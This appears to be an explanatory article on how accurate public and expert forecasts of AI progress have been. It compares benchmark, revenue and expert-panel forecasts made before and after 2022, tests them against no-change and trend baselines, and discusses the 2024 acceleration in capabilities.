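The last prediction is still open. Amodei told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that "we might be six to twelve months away", according to Sengupta in *Anthropic CEO's chilling prediction*. In August, two of the three forecasters of a similar milestone, an automated coder, gave it a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, and the third gave it a lower chance.

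Amodei's "might" can't be scored because it doesn't state a probability. If he meant 50%, a miss would give him a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a forecaster who had no information and said 50%. If he meant 90%, a miss would give him 0.81, which is a serious error.

Sam Altman has said that OpenAI was "roughly right" on technology and "pretty wrong" on its social and economic effects (Wolfe 2026, *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*). In The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*, he says he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by now. The admission may be sincere, but he and Amodei both softened their warnings while their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Wolfe suggests that they may also have wanted to avoid alarming people.

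AI Forecast Ledger counts one hit among its five settled predictions, the Olympiad gold medal. It aims to record the most prominent public predictions, and the ones that get attention tend to claim that AI will soon do something astonishing, so its list is likely to skew toward overpredictions. One of its four misses, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, predates ChatGPT. Five predictions chosen for their fame can't show whether leaders have become more accurate since then.

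Other collections include predictions that underestimated AI progress. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor marks as false her own 2023 prediction that AI would probably still fail in 2025 at some puzzles that are easy for people, similar to one about writing 20 words with a set pattern of repetitions. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, with foreseeing AI's progress in mathematics in a July 2025 forecast that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy" at the time. That example, too, was worth citing only once the mathematics results were known.

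## Earlier and later forecasts side by side

Todd and Cotra reached opposite verdicts on their own forecasts, and someone who picks records freely from the two periods could support almost any conclusion. A fairer test matches forecasts made by the end of 2022 with later ones that had similar horizons, questions or organisers. No one appears to have published such a comparison, so the averages, shares, log-odds and standard errors in this section are this reference's own calculations from forecasts and outcomes that other people published.

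Two pairs of earlier and later forecasts are fairly comparable. The Hypermind contest of 2021 and AI Digest's open survey both collected forecasts of benchmark scores about a year ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both the 2022 tournament and the later expert panel and recruited experts and superforecasters for each.

### Benchmark scores a year ahead

The contestants made their forecasts nine to ten months before their deadline. The survey's respondents, the later group, forecast slightly further ahead, 11 to 13 months before theirs. Each set of forecasts covers four benchmarks scored in percent. The averages exclude RE-Bench because it uses a different scale.

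In the contest, the forecasts for the two language benchmarks were too low, by 37.6 points on MATH and 10.4 points on MMLU. The video recognition forecast was 2.3 points too low (73.0% against a result of 75.3%), and the robust image classification forecast was 3.8 points too high (70.4% against a result of 66.6%).

| Own arithmetic | Contest, forecasts from 2021 | Open survey, forecasts from late 2024 and early 2025 |
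| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean signed error | −11.6 points | −6.6 points |
| Mean absolute error | 13.5 points | 10.1 points |
| Mean signed error, log-odds | −0.58 | −0.27 |
| Mean absolute error, log-odds | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Share of the gain forecast, points | 0.28 (MATH and MMLU) | 0.84 |
| Share of the gain forecast, log-odds | 0.34 (MATH and MMLU) | 0.88 |

Each share is the total forecast gain divided by the total actual gain. Including the contest's two other benchmarks would probably raise its share, since forecasters were close on one and too high on the other. The survey's share in points falls from 0.84 to 0.81 if FrontierMath's starting score is the 24% that OpenAI reported for o3 instead of the earlier 2%.

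The later forecasts look better on every measure. They were still too low on average, but the average shortfall in points was a little over half that of the earlier forecasts, and the typical miss was a quarter smaller. However, a few changes to the data show that most of the survey's apparent advantage comes from a single contest result.

| Own arithmetic, in points | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error |
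| --- | --- | --- |
| Contest, all four benchmarks | −11.6 | 13.5 |
| Contest without MATH | −3.0 | 5.5 |
| Contest with the MATH deadline one day earlier | −0.8 | 5.6 |
| Contest plus one Metaculus forecast from 2021 | −9.6 | 11.1 |
| Survey, all four benchmarks | −6.6 | 10.1 |
| Survey without Cybench | −2.1 | 6.8 |

MATH accounts for 92% of the contest's total squared error. Without it, the 2021 contestants were more accurate than the survey's respondents, even if the survey's worst item is also excluded. This also holds in log-odds, where the mean absolute error is 0.25 for the contest without MATH and 0.38 for the survey without Cybench. If the contest's deadline had been one day earlier, before Google published Minerva, its average miss would have been a little over half the survey's.

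There is no good reason to delete MATH from the record, since Google published Minerva in time and forecasters should have allowed for a jump of that kind. But a difference that depends on one publication date can't support a claim about how forecasting in general has changed. The gap between the two mean signed errors is also small compared with its uncertainty, at 5.1 points with a standard error of about 11 by the usual formula. Even that formula assumes independent errors, and errors on benchmarks in the same year aren't independent.

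The fourth row adds an ordinary question from the same year, Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be*. In January 2022, its 48 forecasters expected a best score of 87%, and the result was 88.3%. In Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2021), from the same round of questions, the crowd expected 124 and the index reached only 121.13. Forecasters in 2021 could evidently predict scores on a mature benchmark that was improving slowly, but they were far off on language, where a new method of training and prompting raised scores within months.

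The later forecasters seem to have stated their uncertainty better. Two of the contest's four results fell outside the crowd's 90% interval. In the open survey, the 80% ranges that respondents gave contained the result 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, and 77% once revenue and public concern are included (own arithmetic from Epoch AI's figures). The two checks differ because the contest check tests a pooled distribution and the survey check tests individual ranges, and because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be.

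### The tournament and the panel

In 2022 the tournament's experts and superforecasters underpredicted all four AI outcomes for which the institute has published figures. The panel's forecasts have mostly been too low as well. Its two forecasts for the end of 2025, on FrontierMath and on AI-assisted work hours, were too low, and AI had passed its 2026 coding forecast before 2026 began. The panel's other 2026 forecasts can't be judged too high until the year ends.

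The relationship between the two groups has changed more than the direction of their error.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022: MATH at least as high as the eventual result | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| 2022: Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| 2022: artificial general intelligence by 2030 | 9% | 1% |
| 2022: cost of the largest AI experiment by 2024 | $60 million | $35 million |
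| 2025: FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | 31% | Close to experts |
| 2025: AI-assisted work hours at the end of 2025 | About 4% | About 4% |
| 2026: task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 2026: year AI completes eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 |

The third row comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The question in that row depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that such a system exists, so it is open until 2030. In 2022 the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on every row. In the panel the two groups are level on the first two rows, and by 2026 the superforecasters expected slightly more. On the panel's question about how much AI will have changed society by 2040, experts still gave the higher answer, but the gap had halved.

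Todd writes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress over the last 18 months the most, and that AI experts did better. That was true of the 2022 tournament, but the panel's median forecasts hardly support it. On work hours and FrontierMath, superforecasters and AI experts would have made nearly the same error.

The gap between superforecasters and experts may have narrowed because superforecasters learned from their misses, but the makeup of the expert group also changed. The tournament's AI figures came from a handful of AI specialists, while economists and policy analysts make up more than half of the panel's experts. A group with a smaller share of specialists would probably give lower forecasts on technical questions, which would narrow the gap even if no superforecaster had changed their mind.

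The experts' forecasts show little sign of better calibration. The tournament's four AI outcomes fell on average at about the 75th percentile of the experts' distributions, and the FrontierMath result fell at about the 74th for the panel's median expert. The panel's shorter horizon should make its distributions narrower, so the same percentile means a smaller miss in points. But relative to their own uncertainty, the experts as a group still underestimated progress about as much as in 2022.

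### Direction of error by type of quantity

An average over all AI questions hides most of what forecasters got wrong, because the direction depends on what they were forecasting.

| Quantity | Forecasts up to the end of 2022 | Forecasts from 2023 on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks of capability | Too low in the contest, the tournament and the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament | Mostly too low or about right; too high on SWE-bench Verified |
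| Resistance to deliberate attack | Too high on one benchmark | No scored forecast |
| Computing power | Too high for chips and supercomputers, too low for spending on training runs | On schedule in *AI 2027*; one forecast of training spending came too early |
| Number of publications | Too high | No scored forecast |
| Revenue and company value | Slightly too high for economic indicators, possibly by chance | Revenue far too low; one valuation milestone came later than forecast |
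| Use at work | No scored forecast | Too low, from an outdated starting value |
| Public attention | No scored forecast | Too high |

Only the rows on benchmarks, computing power and money have entries for both periods. Benchmark forecasts tended to predict too little progress in both periods, but less so in the later one. SWE-bench Verified is the exception. The AI Futures Project noted that its scenario had overestimated scores on that test, as the open survey had. The two groups may have made the same mistake, or the test's flawed problems may have held scores down in both cases.

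The computing row compares forecasts of different things. Metaculus users in 2019 and 2020 forecast hardware prices and supercomputer speeds, while the tournament's participants forecast the cost of a training run. A later forecast of training costs missed in the other direction. State of AI Report's *Predictions*, a scorecard by the publishers of an annual review of the industry, includes their 2023 prediction that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. They graded it a miss a year later, and say that events have since overtaken it. They count three hits, one partial hit and four misses among their eight hardware predictions, and say their misses overall came more from timing than from direction.

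Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have no real counterpart before 2023, when economic questions covered things like the market value of large technology companies. The most striking error of the later period, the underprediction of that revenue, therefore can't be compared with an earlier one, and neither can the clearest overprediction, that of public concern. Comparing the earlier benchmark forecasts with the later forecasts of public concern would suggest that forecasters had gone from predicting too little to predicting too much, but the two sets measure different things.

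Epoch AI suggests that the open survey's respondents did worse on effects outside the laboratory partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. The outdated starting figure for revenue fits that explanation. The public concern forecasts fit it less well, because Gallup had published a series and respondents could have predicted no change.

By contrast, *2025 in AI predictions* found that individuals' published predictions about 2025, made in 2023, 2024 or 2025, mostly overestimated advances in capability. This is compatible with the survey results, because people can answer a questionnaire without having a striking claim to make.

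### Against the simple rules

If forecasts improved because people became better at forecasting, later forecasters should beat simple baselines by a wider margin than earlier forecasters did. The baselines here are a no-change forecast and a trend extrapolation, both made on the same date as the forecast they are compared with.

On MATH and MMLU, a forecast of no change in 2021 would have missed by 33.5 points on average. The contestants missed by 24.0, an error 28% smaller. On the survey's four benchmarks, a no-change forecast from the values that respondents saw would have missed by 39.9 points, while the median forecasts missed by 10.1, an error 75% smaller. If the baseline is instead the best scores that existed at the end of December 2024, including some that respondents didn't have, the no-change error falls to 30.2 points and the reduction to two thirds (all own arithmetic). This is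 the best evidence that the later forecasters were more skilful. It also rules out the explanation that the later questions were easier because scores changed less, since the later benchmarks moved at least as far.

A no-change forecast is a weak opponent when everything is rising, though, and trends are harder to beat.

| Later forecast (errors are own arithmetic) | Forecasters | No change | Trend |
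| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025, panel experts | −9.7 points | −21.7 points | −6.7 points on a straight line |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025, open survey | −$14.4 billion | −$25.7 billion | −$11.2 billion if it tripled from the corrected start |
| Public concern, end of 2025, open survey | +1.4 points | −0.2 points | Not available |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025, *AI 2027* | +10.5 points | −2.5 points | Not available |

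The forecasters did not beat the trend in either of the two cases where there is one to compare, though both comparisons somewhat favor the trend. The tripling comes from the upper end of the growth rates that Epoch AI found in respondents' explanations, and it starts from the $6.4 billion that analysts worked out later. Tripling the $4.7 billion that respondents saw gives $14.1 billion, which is slightly less accurate than their median forecast of $16 billion.

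The FrontierMath trend depends heavily on the scale. A straight line in points reaches 34% by the end of 2025, which was too low. A straight line in log-odds through the same two scores, 1% and 19%, reaches 77%, which was 36 points too high. A score of 1% on a test of about 300 problems is three correct answers, and a couple more or fewer would change the log-odds slope a great deal. "Extend the trend" is therefore a less definite rule than it seems when the benchmark is new, as most benchmarks in forecasting questions now are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so question writers must keep choosing tests with a short history.

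Earlier forecasters did no better against trends. The tournament's individual participants did not beat either rule, though most of its scored items weren't about AI.

### The speed-up of 2024

Extending a trend also fails when the trend changes, as one did in 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year after it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes this as a 90% acceleration and reports a similar acceleration, of 40%, in METR's measure of task length, dated to October 2024.

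Both changes roughly coincide with the first reasoning models. Epoch AI also points to the companies' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers. In a later analysis, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning.

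Nobody could have read these numbers off a chart at the time. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the highest score on the index rose by only 1.4 points, so progress looked almost flat in early 2024. The figure of eight points a year relies on data that Epoch AI extended back to December 2021, and Epoch advises caution with the data from before 2023. By early 2025, there had been a few months of fast gains, but nobody could tell whether they were a one-off jump or a new pace.

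Todd says that many of his forecasts from that time fell about halfway between the two trends. Someone who thinks the old and new paces are equally likely to hold should forecast the average, 11.5 points a year. If the new pace holds, that forecast is 3.5 points too low after one year and seven points too low after two, and it predicts 77% of the gain over any period. If progress had returned to the old pace, the forecast would have been too high by the same amounts. A forecaster can therefore be unbiased beforehand and still underpredict if the new pace holds.

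We can try this from two starting points in the index's own record. The best score rose from 142.7 (o1) in December 2024 to 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) a year later, and from 150.0 (GPT-5) in August 2025 to 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) ten months later.

| Error in index points (own arithmetic) | December 2024 to December 2025 | August 2025 to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | −12.4 | −12.5 |
| Old pace, 8 a year | −4.5 | −5.8 |
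| Halfway, 11.5 a year | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| New pace, 15 a year | +2.4 | +0.1 |

A halfway forecast made in December 2024 would have been only slightly too low for 2025, because o1 was already well above the trend, and a forecast at the full new pace would have been too high. In August 2025, when the panel began, a halfway forecast would have been clearly too low, and one at the new pace almost exactly right. The published results fit this quite well. The open survey's benchmark forecasts for 2025 captured 88% of the gain in log-odds. The panel's FrontierMath forecast from summer 2025 captured 61%, between the 53% implied by the old pace and the 77% implied by a halfway forecast. The comparison is rough, since one benchmark needn't follow the index and the scores of single models are uncertain by two or three points.

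The error of a halfway forecast in percentage points depends on how high the score is. Suppose a benchmark score starts at 20% and the new pace adds 2 to its log-odds each year. After one year the score is 65% and the halfway forecast is 54%, which is 11 points too low. After two years the score is 93% and the forecast is 84%, which is nine points too low. The error in capability, measured in log-odds, doubles over the second year even though the error in percentage points shrinks.

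It is less certain how general the speed-up was. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of trend curve on four measures of capability. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted scores up to six months later, then added one more observation and repeated this. On the index, METR's task lengths and a set of mathematics benchmarks, progress had clearly sped up, and the best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best.

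An analyst using the two-line method in 2026 knows which models belong on the second line, but forecasters in mid-2024 could not, because that line had no points yet. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, subjects in which a computer can check the answers and companies can train models directly. Forecasting questions also favour these subjects, because checkable answers make the questions easy to resolve. The acceleration therefore affected the benchmarks that people were asked to forecast.

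The change in April 2024 can't explain the errors of 2021 and 2022 in the same way, because Minerva appeared almost two years before it and GPT-4 a year before. Of the earlier misses, only the Olympiad forecast clearly covers a period that includes the change, since AI reached gold level 15 months afterward.

### Did better methods make the difference?

In the later period, organisers gave forecasters up-to-date scores to start from, recruited larger groups, paid some forecasters for accuracy and asked more questions with fixed dates. These changes might have improved forecasts, but the models and respondents also changed, so the useful comparisons are those where some of these things stayed the same.

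In the open survey, the median FrontierMath forecast went from about 30 points too low to about 10 points too high after OpenAI announced o3. The survey's method didn't change, but the error changed by 40 points, which is more than the difference between the contest and the survey.

Hypermind's forecasts can also be compared across years, because it ran the same questions on the same platform in successive years. Its forecast for MMLU was 10.4 points too low in the first year and 13.9 points too low in the second, although by then the contestants had seen the first year's results. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks the Metaculus crowd and his own forecasts first and the Hypermind forecasters last. A contestant who took part in both Hypermind and the tournament suggested in the comments that Hypermind's traders were less informed, and that displaying the current record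 pulled the less informed traders' forecasts towards it. Another reader wondered whether some of the forecasts were a year old and had never been updated.

If showing people the current record lowers their forecasts, AI Digest's survey had the same problem, because it also gave everyone the current scores. It is hard to say whether giving people a starting value helps. They don't have to guess it, but two of the survey's largest underpredictions, on Cybench and revenue, started from values that were too low.

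Later forecasters' ranges contained the actual results more often, probably in part because these forecasters were allowed to say how unsure they were. Hypermind limited the width of forecasters' distributions. Removing that limit would make results fall inside the ranges more often without moving the median forecasts.

Steinhardt thought the experts of 2022 looked better than those of 2021 partly because writing down a number for a small reward takes more effort than giving an opinion in casual conversation. If so, the change in method improved the forecasts, but nobody can measure the improvement because no scores exist for the casual opinions.

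A Metaculus forecast from August 2023 suggests that information matters more. The crowd predicted 2024 scores of 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU. Steinhardt calculated that this implied an even chance that the MMLU result would exceed the tournament superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a one-in-four chance that the MATH result would. On the usual reading of the institute's figures, both results fell just below that percentile, at about the 93rd for MMLU and the 91st for MATH. So the crowd's median for MMLU was close, and if anything slightly too high. Metaculus users worked in the same way as they had in 2022, but they had seen GPT-4 and were forecasting about a year less far ahead.

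### The other explanations

Shorter horizons can't explain the results of the contest and the survey, because the later horizon was the longer one. They do make the panel look more accurate, as well as any average of a whole website's forecasts. The panel's experts had a horizon about a quarter as long as the tournament's but no better percentile, so their result looks less impressive.

The change of respondents is harder to dismiss. The contest drew professional forecasters with little reason to follow AI, while the open survey drew people who followed it closely and expected human-level machines by about 2030. In the July 2022 results, groups differed by more than ten points on one question. But the open survey's respondents scored about the same whether they expected human-level AI early or late, so knowledge of the field may help forecasters more than optimism about it does.

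The 100% ceiling on test scores could make the later forecasts look more accurate, because two of the survey's four benchmarks ended above 80% and none of the contest's did. In log-odds, which correct for this, the mean absolute error fell by 19% from the contest to the survey, compared with 25% in percentage points, so ceilings explain at most a small part of the improvement. RE-Bench ended at 1.13, well below its maximum of about 1.8. Many answers to the survey were quick ones, and some respondents forecast scores above that maximum, apparently without having looked at it.

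Luck has affected forecasts in both periods, and a forecast can be almost exact when its errors cancel. Steinhardt's forecast for MATH in 2023 missed by 1.4 points, and he later checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. The score had risen about 18 points from its starting value. He attributed four of these points to a better-proportioned model, five to a larger one, two to more training data and eight to a technique for teaching models to reason in steps, and subtracted one for the use of less mathematical text. He hadn't considered the extra data or the possibility that a change would lower the score. He judged his reasoning "good but not great".

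Forecast errors depend as much on the year as on the forecaster. Cotra overpredicted nearly every benchmark for the end of 2025. In mid-January 2026 she forecast the length of software task that AI would complete half the time, and Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March the forecast already seemed clearly too low. She used the same approach both times and forecast about as far ahead, but her error changed direction because models improved faster in early 2026 than they had in 2025. Her 2026 forecast has only been checked against a record that can't fall, which makes a finding of underprediction more likely. Even so, a group's lean in one year is weak evidence of its lean in the next, and most of the evidence on later forecasts comes from 2025 alone.
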